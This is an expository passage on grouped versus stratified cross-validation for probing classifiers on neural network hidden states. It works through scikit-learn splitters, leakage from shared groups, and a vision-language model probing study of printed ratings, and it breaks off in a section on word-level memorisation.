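# Grouped cross-validation for probes of neural network hidden states

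## Probes, folds and groups

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list that one layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word), is a *hidden state*. In the language models discussed below, a hidden state contains a few thousand numbers, which people can't interpret by looking at them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or a photograph shows rain, from hidden states. Researchers train the probe on many hidden states with known labels, without changing the network itself. If the probe also predicts the labels of hidden states outside its training data, the layer carries the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but this does not show that the network uses the property.

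Probing datasets rarely consist of unrelated examples. A dataset may include several captions for one photograph, ten answers to one question, or one person's replies to a whole questionnaire. Examples that share a source form a *group*. If a group is split between training and testing, a probe can score well by detecting features of the source instead of the property being studied. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set in each split. In published comparisons, switching to grouped cross-validation has changed scores by between zero and more than thirty percentage points, and some scores rose.

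Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such probes as a tool for studying what the layers of a network do. In their experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. Their explanation was that training forces the last layer to separate the classes linearly, and the layers below follow.

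Probe accuracy need not rise steadily with depth when the network never had to output the property. Researchers therefore fit a separate probe at every layer and plot its accuracy on held-out examples against depth. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models do sums, is typical. It fits one logistic probe per layer for each quantity, such as a carry or a digit of the result, and takes test accuracy near 100% as the sign that the quantity has formed at that layer. Accuracy can vary widely between layers. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes at all layers of six language models. For Qwen-3B-Instruct, the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, averaged 68.8% over the layers and reached 80.0% at the best one. Gao and colleagues chose that layer on separate validation data. Choosing it by test score would inflate the result,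 so nested cross-validation makes the choice with a second round of folds inside each training set.

### Twelve rows and three folds

A small example dataset has six street photographs, two each from Lyon, Osaka and Quito, and each photograph has one true caption and one false caption. A model that accepts images and text processes each photograph with each of its captions, which gives twelve hidden states at one layer. A *row* is a hidden state together with its label, and the probe trains and is scored on rows. The label could be whether the street is wet, which is the same for both captions of a photograph, or whether the caption is true, which differs between them.

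A classifier can get every training row right by memorising the labels, so accuracy on those rows is worthless as evidence. With only twelve rows, however, permanently setting some aside for testing would leave few for training. *k*-fold cross-validation uses every row for both training and testing. It divides the rows into *k* parts, called *folds*. With *k* = 3, one probe trains on folds 2 and 3 and predicts fold 1, another trains on folds 1 and 3 and predicts fold 2, and a third trains on folds 1 and 2 and predicts fold 3. Each row gets one *out-of-fold prediction*, from a probe that did not train on its fold. The usual score is the mean of the *k* test accuracies.

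Any other step that learns from the data also belongs inside the cross-validation loop. If the analyst standardises the hidden states, for example, the means and standard deviations must come from the training folds alone. Scikit-learn is the most common Python library for this work, and its *Cross-validation* guide also cautions against pooling the out-of-fold predictions and scoring them as one set, because *k* different probes made them. With folds of equal size, pooling gives the same accuracy as averaging the fold scores. It can give a different AUROC, the probability that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, because the scores of different probes may lie on different scales.

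All of this guards against *leakage*, which is information in the training data about the test rows that would be absent in the use the score is meant to describe. A photograph shared by training and test rows can therefore be leakage for one purpose and fair evidence for another.

### Stratifying by city and grouping by city

"Stratified by city" and "grouped by city" sound alike but describe opposite operations. A stratified split gives every fold about the same share of each city, so every city appears in every fold. A grouped split puts all rows of a city into one fold. The table shows both splits for the twelve rows, along with a third that is stratified by label and grouped by photograph. The last three columns contain fold numbers.

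| Row | City | Photo | Caption | Street | Stratified by city | Grouped by city | Stratified by street, grouped by photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon | A | true | wet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Lyon | A | false | wet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Lyon | B | true | wet | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Lyon | B | false | wet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Osaka | C | true | wet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Osaka | C | false | wet | 2 | 2 | 3 |
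| 7 | Osaka | D | true | dry | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | Osaka | D | false | dry | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Quito | E | true | dry | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | Quito | E | false | dry | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | Quito | F | true | dry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | Quito | F | false | dry | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the city-stratified split, a probe tested on fold 1 has already trained on rows from Lyon, Osaka and Quito. The split is still row-level, so it can place a group's rows in both the training and test sets. Photographs B, C, D and E each have their two captions in different folds.

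With grouping by city, the probe tested on Lyon trains only on Osaka and Quito. All Lyon rows are wet, so the test fold contains a single class and AUROC is undefined. The training labels are also unbalanced, with two wet rows and six dry.

The last column corrects the imbalance without splitting any photograph across folds. Each fold holds one wet and one dry photograph, each with both its captions. Cities are still split (Lyon is in folds 1 and 2), so the score measures performance on new photographs from cities already in the training data, not on new cities.

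Published methods sections sometimes blur the distinction between stratified and grouped splits. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues, 2026) uses "stratify by group" for a split in which no group appears in both the training and test sets, which this report calls a grouped split. The safe way to identify the kind of split is to look for a statement of what may not appear in both sets.

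### The scikit-learn splitters

`KFold` cuts the rows into *k* consecutive blocks, or into random ones if the user switches shuffling on. It disregards labels and groups alike.

`StratifiedKFold` balances one variable across the folds, normally the label. To stratify by city, the user passes the city in place of the label. scikit-learn's scoring function uses this splitter by default for classifiers when the user specifies only a number of folds. If the user also passes groups, the splitter issues a warning and ignores them. scikit-learn's developers say they introduced stratification for an engineering reason, to avoid folds that lack a class and crash the calculation. They add that it makes folds artificially similar, so the spread of scores across folds understates the uncertainty. This is one argument for using bootstrap intervals instead of that spread.

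Neither splitter shuffles by default, and this can hide the problem. On the table as printed, plain `KFold` happens to return the three cities, and `StratifiedKFold` on the street label happens to return exactly the last column. Both results depend on the row order and on every photograph having two captions. Shuffling the rows or adding a third caption to photograph A can remove the protection without any error message.

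`GroupKFold` takes a group identifier for each row and keeps each group in a single fold. Without shuffling, it assigns groups from largest to smallest, each to the fold with the fewest rows. With shuffling, it assigns equal numbers of groups to the folds regardless of group size, so the folds can have very different numbers of rows. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) used it with five folds, grouped by author, to train classifiers to tell human writing histories from machine-made ones.

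`LeaveOneGroupOut` uses each group as the test set once. On the twelve rows, it gives three rounds if the group is the city and six if it is the photograph. With six rounds, every test set is all wet or all dry, so accuracy is the only usable score for the street label.

`StratifiedGroupKFold` produced the last column of the table. It keeps groups whole and balances the label as far as that allows. Checking every possible arrangement would take too long, so it uses a greedy rule, which the code on GitVerse spells out:

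1. For every group, count its rows in each class.
2. Order the groups by the standard deviation of those counts across the classes, largest first. A big group with a single label comes early, a small or evenly mixed one late.
3. Add the next group to each fold in turn, on trial. For each trial, compute the share of each class's rows that every fold would hold, take the standard deviation of those shares across the folds, and average over the classes.
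4. Leave the group in the fold with the lowest average. If folds tie, choose the one with the fewest rows.
5. Go on to the next group. No group moves again once it has a place.

All six photographs in the small table tie in the sort order, so A comes first and goes to fold 1. If B joined it, the three folds would hold 2/3, 0 and 0 of the wet rows, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If B went to an empty fold instead, the shares would be 1/3, 1/3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.16. B therefore goes to fold 2 and, by the same reasoning, C goes to fold 3. The dry photographs follow the same pattern.

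The rule keeps each group whole, so it cannot always balance the classes across folds. scikit-learn's reference page *StratifiedGroupKFold* gives an example with 17 rows, 6 of them positive, in eight groups. The positives come from three groups, which contain three, two and one of them. Perfect balance would put two positives in each of three folds, but the group with three cannot be split, so the folds end up with three positives out of six rows, two out of six and one out of five. No better arrangement exists for those groups. Where a few groups hold most of the rows, the developers expect the result to be hardly more balanced than that of `GroupKFold`. They also acknowledge that the greedy order can miss a perfect balance that does exist, and they recommend `GroupKFold` when all groups have a similar mix of classes. Shuffling helps only a little because it reorders only groups with the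 same standard deviation in step 2, so a new random seed may change very little.

Too few groups cause more serious failures. The code stops with an error if there are more folds than groups. Its other checks count the rows of each class, not the groups, so a class with fifty rows from a single photograph passes them all. But those rows must all go in one fold, and when that fold is the test set, the probe has no training example of the class. Younes and colleagues handled this problem by hand. They capped the number of folds at the number of groups available per class, and scored a fold only if every class in it also occurred in training. Two of their label types had too few groups even for that, so for those they went back to a split stratified by label alone.

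### Why a probe can recognise a group

A linear probe can memorise photographs if the hidden states have enough dimensions. In *p* dimensions, a linear boundary can reproduce any labelling of *p* + 1 points, barring special alignments, so a probe on hidden states with 2,048 entries can fit any labels for 2,049 rows. Probing work is often in this range. Gao and colleagues note that the dimension can equal or exceed the number of labelled rows, and that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable by a linear boundary. When the separation is complete, logistic regression has no finite solution without a penalty on the size of the weights, so they add one.

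High dimension also means that directions specific to different groups overlap little. Two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The rows of one photograph have features in common (its colours, its layout, the objects in it) that form a direction few other photographs share, and the probe can put weight on that direction while barely changing its predictions for other photographs. This is an idealisation, because real hidden states are less evenly spread than random vectors, but it is enough to make the concern serious.

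A comparison outside neural networks shows what happens when a classifier lacks this room. Wesley (2026), in *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers*, predicted whether a person had been at a place from 15 hand-made features, mostly distances in the text. Switching from `StratifiedKFold` over person-place pairs to `StratifiedGroupKFold` by document cut one tree-based classifier, ExtraTrees, from 0.730 to 0.363. The measure was recall averaged over three classes, for which guessing gives 0.333, so nearly all of the apparent skill was gone. Logistic regression fell less, from 0.542 to 0.395. Wesley's reading is that trees can memorise the patterns of a document and logistic regression cannot so easily. That seems right for 15 features. It would be a mistake to take it as a clean bill of health for linear probes on thousands of them. (Wesley also blames people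 and places that recur across documents, but grouping by document does nothing about those.)

### What a row-level split does to the score

A simple model shows which way the score moves. Write the hidden state of a row as

h = a + y·u + e

where *a* is the group part, the same for all rows of a group; *u* is the direction in which the network encodes the label; *y* is the label, +1 or −1; and *e* is noise peculiar to the row. Let A be the squared length of *a* (take it to be equal for all groups) and B the squared length of *u*. If the layer does not encode the label at all, B is zero. Suppose further that the group parts, *u* and the noise are all nearly at right angles to one another, as unrelated directions in high dimensions are.

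Now take the simplest probe there is, whose weight vector *w* is the sum of y·h over the *n* training rows. For balanced classes this is the difference between the class means, up to scale. Its score for a test row is the product w·h. Multiply this by the test row's true label and call the result the margin: positive if the probe is right, negative if it is wrong. Almost all the cross terms vanish, and what remains is

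margin ≈ n·B + A·y·S

where *S* is the sum of the labels of those training rows that belong to the test row's own group. Every training row contributes to the term for the label. Only relatives contribute to the term for the group. A grouped split leaves no relatives in training, so *S* is zero and the margin is n·B, plus noise.

**The label is constant within a group.** The wet street is an example of this case. With *m* relatives in training, S equals m·y and the margin is n·B + m·A, so the group term always helps. Even when B is zero, the probe is right about every row that has a relative in training. In the city-stratified column of the table, eight of the twelve rows have one, and the probe is at chance on the other four. Its expected accuracy is therefore 10 out of 12, or 83%, for a property that the layer does not encode. Larger groups inflate the accuracy further. In a random five-fold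 split of a large dataset, each relative has about an 80% chance of being in the training rows, so a row with nine relatives almost certainly has some there.

Younes and colleagues cut each of 100 source tables into ten overlapping fragments, turned every fragment into a vector by twelve different methods, and trained logistic regression to predict the kind of table a fragment came from, a label shared by all fragments of a table. On synthetic tables, a method that hashes the fragment's text scored 0.99 when folds were only stratified by label and 0.63 when they also kept all fragments of a table in the same fold. A graph-based encoder, Armadillo, fell from 0.72 to 0.40. The averaged hidden states of ConTextTab, a neural network for tabular data, fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.74. A hash of little more than the column names stayed at 0.88, presumably because tables of one kind have the same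 columns and that vector contains nothing else to distinguish them. This uneven inflation is a bigger problem than the inflation itself because it changes how the methods rank. Text hashing scores 19 points above ConTextTab under the first split and 11 points below it under the second. Across all twelve methods, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51.

**Each group holds every label once.** This is the case when each photograph has one true and one false caption. If a test row's partner is in training, it carries the opposite label, so S equals −y and the margin is n·B − A. The group term now lowers the margin, and where the label is weakly encoded, recognising the photograph leads to the wrong answer. With B at zero, the city-stratified column gives 2 out of 12, or 17%, the complement of the 83% above. The same reasoning applies with more than two labels, because the test row's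 relatives in training hold every label except the right one.

Splitting paired examples between training and test rows can push a probe's score far below chance, and the result can be mistaken for a finding. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports this mistake in its own first version. The probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, from a dataset with one of each for every request. It scored 21.75%, which the first version presented as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. However, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training rows. When the split kept each pair together, the probe scored 54.9%, a little above chance.

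**Labels are independent of groups.** If a coin toss decides whether each row's caption is in capitals, a relative's label gives no information about the test row's label. *S* is then zero on average, and the group term adds noise with no preferred direction. An uninformative layer scores 50% under either split.

A common check on probes, training them on random labels, cannot detect memory for groups if the labels are drawn row by row. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gave 1,000 hidden states random labels and ran the same five-fold procedure as for the real comparison. Accuracy stayed at chance in all three models tested, with no layer above 0.53, while the real labels gave a peak accuracy of 0.99 or more. This addresses the concern that the probe could separate any two sets of hidden states. But labels drawn row by row are independent of groups, so accuracy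 stays at chance even when related rows fall on both sides of the split. Permutation tests that shuffle labels over single rows have the same limitation. To expose memory for groups, one would give each whole group a single random label and keep the row-level split; accuracy clearly above 50% would then come from recognizing the source. Control tasks, which assign arbitrary labels to words, rest on a similar idea.

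Unlike the cruder sum-of-rows probe, logistic regression can learn to give a group's direction no weight if the training set has rows of both labels from that group. This cancels the group part for later rows of the same group. Logistic regression cannot do this for a group with no training rows, so a row-level score may exceed the grouped one even when labels are independent of groups. A gap between the scores from the two splits therefore does not by itself prove a mistake.

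### The split follows the claim

The split between training and test rows should match the claim the score is meant to support. If the claim is that a probe will work on new rows from groups it was trained on, training and test rows should share groups. If the claim is that the probe will work on new groups, or that the layer encodes the property itself rather than a list of sources, the test groups must be left out of training entirely. The grouped score is usually lower, but it is not a more accurate version of the other score, because the two measure different kinds of generalization.

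Younes and colleagues needed both grouped and row-level splits. They held out whole source tables when probing for the kind of table. They could not do this when probing for the identity of the source table, because holding out a table removes its class from training, and a probe cannot predict a class missing from its training data. For that label they kept the row-level split, with different fragments of the same tables in the training and test sets, and described the result as recognition within a known set. The probe is supposed to use the content these fragments share, though the same overlap would be leakage when predicting the kind of table.

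Rows can also belong to several groups at once, and a split may hold out one kind of group but not another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied how a language model represents the opinions of demographic groups, with each row holding one group's answers to one survey question. The probe was always tested on a demographic group absent from its training data, and the strength of its weight penalty was chosen inside the training fold. But the same questions appeared in both training and test data, so a probe could have done fairly well by learning how people in general answer each one. The study therefore used a baseline that predicts, for every question, the average answer of the remaining groups, and counted only the probe's margin over this baseline as information about the new group.

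Sometimes the dataset has no column for the group that matters. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether an object has wheels, and most of the positive examples are vehicles. Even if all rows for "lorry" are in the test fold, the probe can learn to detect vehicles from "van" and "bus" in the training data. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) examined this problem for linear probes on many attributes. Under random splits, probes did better on attributes whose positive examples came mostly from one broad category, which suggests that they relied on the category. When the split held out whole clusters of similar items, the correlation between performance and this concentration in one category fell to nearly zero. To claim that a layer encodes "has wheels" and not "is a vehicle", the researcher has to construct such clusters before making any folds and hold out whole clusters.

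## Street images from fourteen cities: two groupings in one study

A published study closely parallels the twelve-row table of street photographs. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed numbers on street images to test whether the numbers influence vision-language models' ratings, then trained probes to find which layers carry the printed number and which carry the rating. The cross-validation keeps all versions of an image in one fold and spreads every city evenly over the folds. This split works well for the probe that predicts the printed number, but it doesn't show how much of the rating probe's score comes from recognising the city.

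### Seven hundred images, six printed ratings

Shalankin took 50 Google Street View images at random points in each of 14 cities, including Cairo, Lagos, London, Mumbai, São Paulo and Tokyo. He then made six versions of each of the 700 images, for a total of 4,200 stimuli. Each version has the text "Rate this image as X/10" in black on a white box at a random position, with X replaced by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Shalankin prompted each model to score the visual appeal of the image from 0 to 10.

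The printed numbers changed the scores of all six models. They explained between 18% of the variance in a model's scores (η² = 0.18, for Gemma-4-E4B) and 77% (η² = 0.77, for Qwen3-VL-8B). In one prompting mode, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated a printed 2, 4, 6 or 8 every time. This result does not depend on any split because it needs no probe.

The probes cover the five models that Shalankin could run locally, all of which have hidden states with 2,560 entries. At every layer, a logistic regression predicts which of the six numbers is on the image, where guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. A second probe uses only the 700 clean images, which have no printed text. This probe is a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts the score the model gave the image. Its measure is R², the share of the variance in the held-out scores that the predictions account for. An R²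 of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value is worse.

| Model | "Breakthrough" layer for the number | Saturation layer | Highest accuracy | Best layer for the rating | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 4 (93.8%) | 12 | 100.0% | 16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7 (98.5%) | 14 | 100.0% | 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 (99.8%) | 12 | 100.0% | 20 | 0.69 |
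| Gemma-4-E4B | 6 (99.0%) | 12 | 99.98% | 29 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 12 (98.3%) | 34 | 99.95% | 34 | 0.85 |

All five models end up carrying the number almost without error. On 4,200 stimuli, 99.98% amounts to one mistake and 99.95% to two.

Some of the reported layers are inconsistent with the stated definitions or with each other. The breakthrough layer is defined as the first with accuracy above 95%, yet Shalankin lists MiniCPM-V-4 at layer 4 with 93.8%. Its accuracy is 99.71% at layer 7, so by the stated rule the breakthrough comes at layer 5, 6 or 7. Shalankin describes the number and the rating as becoming readable together in this model, but the rating passes its threshold (an R² of 0.5) at layer 4, one to three layers before the number passes its own. "Saturation" has no stated threshold, and for Gemma-4-E4B it is listed at layer 12 in the results table and at layer 6 in a figure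 caption.

Shalankin's main conclusion is that the probes predict the rating best at deeper layers than those where the number saturates. This holds for four of the five models, not all five as the paper claims, because in Gemma-3-4b both layers are layer 34. The difference is also a matter of degree, since R² for the rating is already about 0.73 at the saturation layer in Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4.

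The ratings come from the models, and no human raters checked them. Shalankin tested whether the ratings depend on the picture. Extreme blur lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's scores by 2.15 points on average, but moderate JPEG compression raised them by 0.69. So R² here measures how well a linear probe at a given layer predicts the model's eventual answer, which may have little to do with quality as people see it.

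### What the folds keep apart

With 50 images per city and five folds, each fold can hold ten images from every city, for a total of 140 images and 840 printed versions. The probe for the number then trains on 560 images in 3,360 versions.

Assigning folds by image keeps the six versions of a street together, which stratifying by city alone would not have done. Shalankin mentions the image-level assignment once, in the overview of the analysis, and elsewhere writes only "5-fold cross-validation, stratified by city". A reader who saw only the shorter description could reasonably conclude that the folds were split by row.

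The simplest way to build such folds is to make a table with one row per image, split it into folds stratified by city, and copy each image's fold number to its six versions. scikit-learn accepts these fold numbers through `PredefinedSplit`. The alternative is `StratifiedGroupKFold`, with the city as the variable to balance and the image as the group. Because the probe trains on the printed number rather than the city, the analyst has to generate these splits first and pass them to the scoring function as lists of row indices.

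Grouping by image is common in probes of vision-language models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes to tell altered images from unaltered ones and put both views of an image in the same fold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes video models, kept each matched pair or set of four in one fold.

Grouping by image also balances the labels in Shalankin's data. Every image carries every number once, so any set of whole images has equal numbers of the six labels, with 560 of each in training and 140 of each in the test fold. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) showed what can happen without this balance in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Holding out a row with one label leaves slightly fewer rows with that label in training, so a model that relies on the training average leans away from the right answer. On purely random data with one row held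 out at a time, their logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23, where 0.5 was the correct result. When every fold had exactly the same mix of labels, the mean returned to 0.50. Grouping by whole images prevents this bias, although it would be slight anyway with 840 rows per fold, because it shrinks as folds grow.

Each city has 50 images with each of the six printed numbers, so recognising the city would not help a probe predict the number. Spreading the cities over all folds is therefore unlikely to have inflated the accuracies much. Accuracy could still be lower on a new city at layers where unfamiliar backgrounds cause errors.

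No split of these images can show whether the probe would work with a different template, however, because all 4,200 versions use the same sentence at the same size on the same white box. The text with 10 is also one digit longer than the rest, so the probe may be able to identify that label from the width of the box. Shalankin accepts that near-perfect accuracy shows linear separability, not a general ability to read text. Testing the probe on another font or wording would require new versions of the images. The study did try other wordings, but only to see how they changed the ratings.

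### Why a row-level split could lower the score

Shalankin did not assign the 4,200 versions to folds one by one, so what follows is inference from the design. Under such a split, a test version with an 8 on it would have, on average, four of its five relatives in the training set. As with the true and false captions, none of these relatives would have the right label, so recognising the street would point to a wrong answer.

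The sum-of-rows probe, again the easiest case, has six weight vectors, one per class. Each is the sum of the training hidden states with one number, and the probe chooses the number whose vector has the largest dot product with the test hidden state. When whole images are in training, all six sums contain the same 560 images, so the images' own contribution is the same in each sum and cancels when the probe compares two numbers.

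Under a row-level split the sums contain different images. For the street in question, the sum for 8 lacks the street while the sums for its training relatives include it. Let A and B again be the squared lengths of the group part (here the image) and the label part (here the printed number). Then, apart from what all six sums share:

score for the true number ≈ 560·B

score for a relative's number ≈ A

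The probe is right only if 560·B is larger than A. At a layer that does not encode the number, B is zero. Accuracy then drops from 16.7% to almost zero, because only about one version in the dataset would have no relative in training.

The wrong labels stop mattering once the number's share of the hidden state, measured in squared length, exceeds 1/560 of the image's share, which is a low threshold. A row-level split should therefore pull accuracy below chance in the earliest layers and leave it unchanged in layers near 100%. A plot of accuracy against depth would then start too low and make the breakthrough look more abrupt than it is.

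Logistic regression can show the same bias in a weaker form. If a street's training versions carry 0, 2, 4 and 6, any weight that raises the street's score for 8 only adds to the training error, so fitting lowers that score. This makes the held-out version, which carries the 8, harder to classify correctly. The effect is weaker at layers where the printed text already separates the four training versions, because little training error remains there. The pairs of preferred and rejected replies showed how large such effects can be in practice.

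### Why it could also raise the score

Street scenes already contain numbers, on shop signs, buses and house fronts. If a new image has a large 4 on a bus, the probe may predict 4 instead of the printed rating. But if the training set includes four versions of the same street with different printed numbers, logistic regression learns to discount the bus, which improves the prediction for the fifth version. Grouping by image keeps all versions of a street out of training when one is tested, so the bus is new and the probe can still make the mistake.

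The same goes for anything else the versions share, such as the colours and layout of the street. This benefit appears only if a layer encodes the number well enough to be useful but not so well that the background never matters. It would therefore appear where accuracy is still rising, between the early layers, where the wrong labels do most harm, and the late layers, where accuracy has no room to rise. Depending on the layer, the row-level score could be lower than the grouped score, higher, or the same. An analyst who compared the two splits only at the best layer would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the images do not matter.

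Shalankin also computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of an image with and without the printed text, which gives a rough idea of which models are most exposed. In Gemma-3-4b, the similarity is 0.983 at layer 1 and reaches 0.999 at layer 15, so the text there accounts for only about 0.2% of the squared length of the hidden state, close to the 1 in 560 at which the sum-of-rows probe begins to fail. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it falls from 0.87 at layer 6 to 0.099 at layer 7, the layer where the number becomes readable, so the text dominates there and the image can do little to mislead the probe. These figures are only suggestive, because raw cosine similarity also includes whatever the hidden states of all images have in common, which doesn't identify any particular street.

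Shalankin stored the hidden states, so checking this would only require refitting the probes on row-level folds, which takes little compute. Both splits use 3,360 training rows, so any gap beyond chance variation would come from having related rows in both the training and test sets.

### The rating probe knows all fourteen cities

The ridge regression has one clean row per image, so assigning folds by image does not affect it. The folds are also stratified by city, so every test image has 40 images from its own city in the training set. With 560 training rows and 2,560 entries per hidden state, the regression has enough weights to learn what each city looks like and how the model tends to score it. The R² values of 0.69 to 0.91 therefore describe performance on new images from these 14 cities.

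*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of damage to power-line towers in drone photographs, documents the same situation. Its image-level split puts no image in both the training and test sets, but all 41 towers in the test set also appear in training images. Only a separate split, in which no tower appears in both sets, tests the model on new towers.

How much the city could contribute to the R² depends on how much the scores differ between cities. Write ρ for the share of their variance that lies between cities. This is the same statistic as the η² that Shalankin computed for the printed numbers, with the city in place of the number. A probe that recognised the city and nothing else would predict the city's average score and reach an R² of about ρ. If the probe gets the city averages right, then

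R² = ρ + (1 − ρ) · R² within cities

Shalankin does not report ρ, though anyone with the scores could calculate it quickly. If ρ were 0.4, the value of 0.85 for Qwen3-VL-4B would correspond to 0.75 within cities, and the 0.69 for Qwen3.5-4B to 0.48. If ρ were 0.8, the 0.85 would correspond to only 0.25 within cities.

Hidden states of vision-language models carry information about place. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a classifier that applies logistic regression to the image features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The classifier's top prediction of an image's location was correct 85.9% of the time. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the locations of landmarks and found R² values of 0.70 and 0.73 for two larger models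 trained on images with text, against 0.39 for a large one trained on images alone. No one has tested whether Shalankin's five models separate these 14 cities, but it would be surprising if they did not.

The rating probe may not rely on the city even if the city can be recognised, and published results on new cities differ widely. *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* (2016) trained image models to predict how safe a street looks to people. In Boston, the correlation with human scores was 0.744 for the model trained on Boston and 0.734 for the one trained on New York. In New York, it was 0.718 for the model trained on New York and 0.693 for the one trained on Boston. *CityRiSE* (2025) reports a much larger drop for one of its baseline models, which predicted economic output from images with an R² of 0.329 in cities it had trained on and −1.046 in new ones. For population, the same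 model's R² fell from 0.268 to 0.091.

Part of this contrast comes from the studies' different measures. If every prediction for a new city is two points too high, the error lowers R² but leaves the correlation unchanged. New York and Boston are also more alike than most pairs among Shalankin's 14 cities. Neither study settles the question for a probe whose target is the network's own output.

A probe tested on held-out cities may still do well in the late layers. The network computes its score with the same weights for every city, so a direction near the output that encodes the score in Paris should also encode it in Lagos. Transfer is more doubtful in the early layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the rating probe already has an R² of 0.72 at layer 1. Shalankin attributes this to a vision encoder that supplies strong information about quality, but it could equally reflect the city, through the light,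 vegetation or building materials. If so, holding out cities would lower R² more in the early layers than in the late ones, which would strengthen Shalankin's conclusion that the rating takes shape in deeper layers.

### Leaving out one city at a time

The rule that the split should match the claim, which Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, also set out for clinical predictions, here calls for 14 rounds with one city left out of each. `LeaveOneGroupOut` produces them if the group is the city:

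1. Set aside all 50 clean images of one city.
2. Standardise the hidden states and choose the ridge penalty using only the other 13 cities. If the result is to rest on one layer, choose that in the same way.
3. Fit the regression on the 650 images of those 13 cities and predict the scores of the 50.
4. Repeat for each city, so that every image has one prediction from a probe that never trained on its city.
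5. For every image, compare the squared error of this prediction with that of the existing five-fold probe, which trained on 40 images of the same city. Average the differences within each city.

The comparison in step 5 uses the same images twice, so differences in difficulty between cities cancel out. It also avoids a misleading drop in R², provided both splits use the same version of R². Calculating R² separately for each city makes that city's own average the reference point and removes the variance between cities from the denominator. With ρ at 0.4, this would lower the R² of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.85 to 0.75 even though the predictions were unchanged, so the drop would not be evidence about transfer.

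Leaving out one city also gives the probe more training data than the five-fold split does (650 images rather than 560), which could hide part of the loss. Training on 43 images from each of the 13 remaining cities, or 559 in all, makes the two amounts nearly equal.

The average error and the correlation within each city distinguish two kinds of error. If the predictions for Mumbai are all too high by about the same amount but rank its images correctly, the probe has found something that carries over and is missing only the city's average level. If the ranking is also wrong, the five-fold R² depended more on which city each image came from.

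The probe for the printed number can go through the same 14 rounds, with 3,900 training versions and 300 test versions in each. Every test city has 50 versions of each number, so every test fold includes all the classes and chance stays at 16.7%. For this probe, the layers around the breakthrough matter most.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, discuss the equivalent choice for medical data between folds that mix several hospitals and folds that leave out one hospital at a time. When both scores matter, they advise reporting each one rather than averaging them. They also recommend showing the result for every group. In their constructed example of 30 people, overall accuracy is 71.0%, but individual accuracies range from 50% to 95%.

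With fourteen cities, there are only 14 such observations, however many images each city has. The spread over the five folds does not measure how results vary between cities, and Shalankin's bootstrap intervals for the number probe don't either if they resample only images or predictions. For Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, Shalankin reports that the gap in R² between the saturation layer and the best layer is more than three standard deviations. If those are standard deviations across folds, which is how the paper reports its regression results, they come from five test sets with an identical mix of cities, and results on new cities would probably vary more.

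The choice of cities also limits the claim. Shalankin picked them for their geographic and economic diversity, which makes the test harder than one on 14 American cities would be, but they are not a random sample of the world's cities. All are large, so even a good result would be weak evidence about small towns. Holding out only parts of each city would not test performance in new cities. *Cross-View Urban Sensing* (2026), which predicts how people perceive streetscapes, assigns 2 km by 2 km squares within each of four cities to training or testing. This limits the overlap between neighbouring streets, but all four cities remain in the training data.

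## Word identity in probes for grammar

A part-of-speech probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on. Most words have the same tag nearly every time they occur, whereas every street image carried every printed number once. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". A probe can learn to connect the hidden state for "walk" with the tag "verb" without picking up anything about the word's role in the sentence.

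Linguists call a word a *type* and each occurrence of it a *token*. In these probes, each row is a token and each group is a type. Because the label is almost constant within a group, the additive model of group and label predicts that words appearing in both the training and test sets should raise the score. Keeping whole sentences together in the split doesn't prevent this, since common words turn up in almost any set of sentences. A high score may therefore show only that the layer encodes which word it is, not grammar.

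### Lexical memorisation in word pairs

Researchers met this problem before they probed language models. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers that decide whether the first of two words implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal". The inputs were word vectors computed from each word's contexts in Wikipedia. They call it *lexical memorisation* when a classifier predicts the label from one particular word in one position of the pair. For example, a classifier trained on many true pairs ending in "animal" may accept any pair with that ending.

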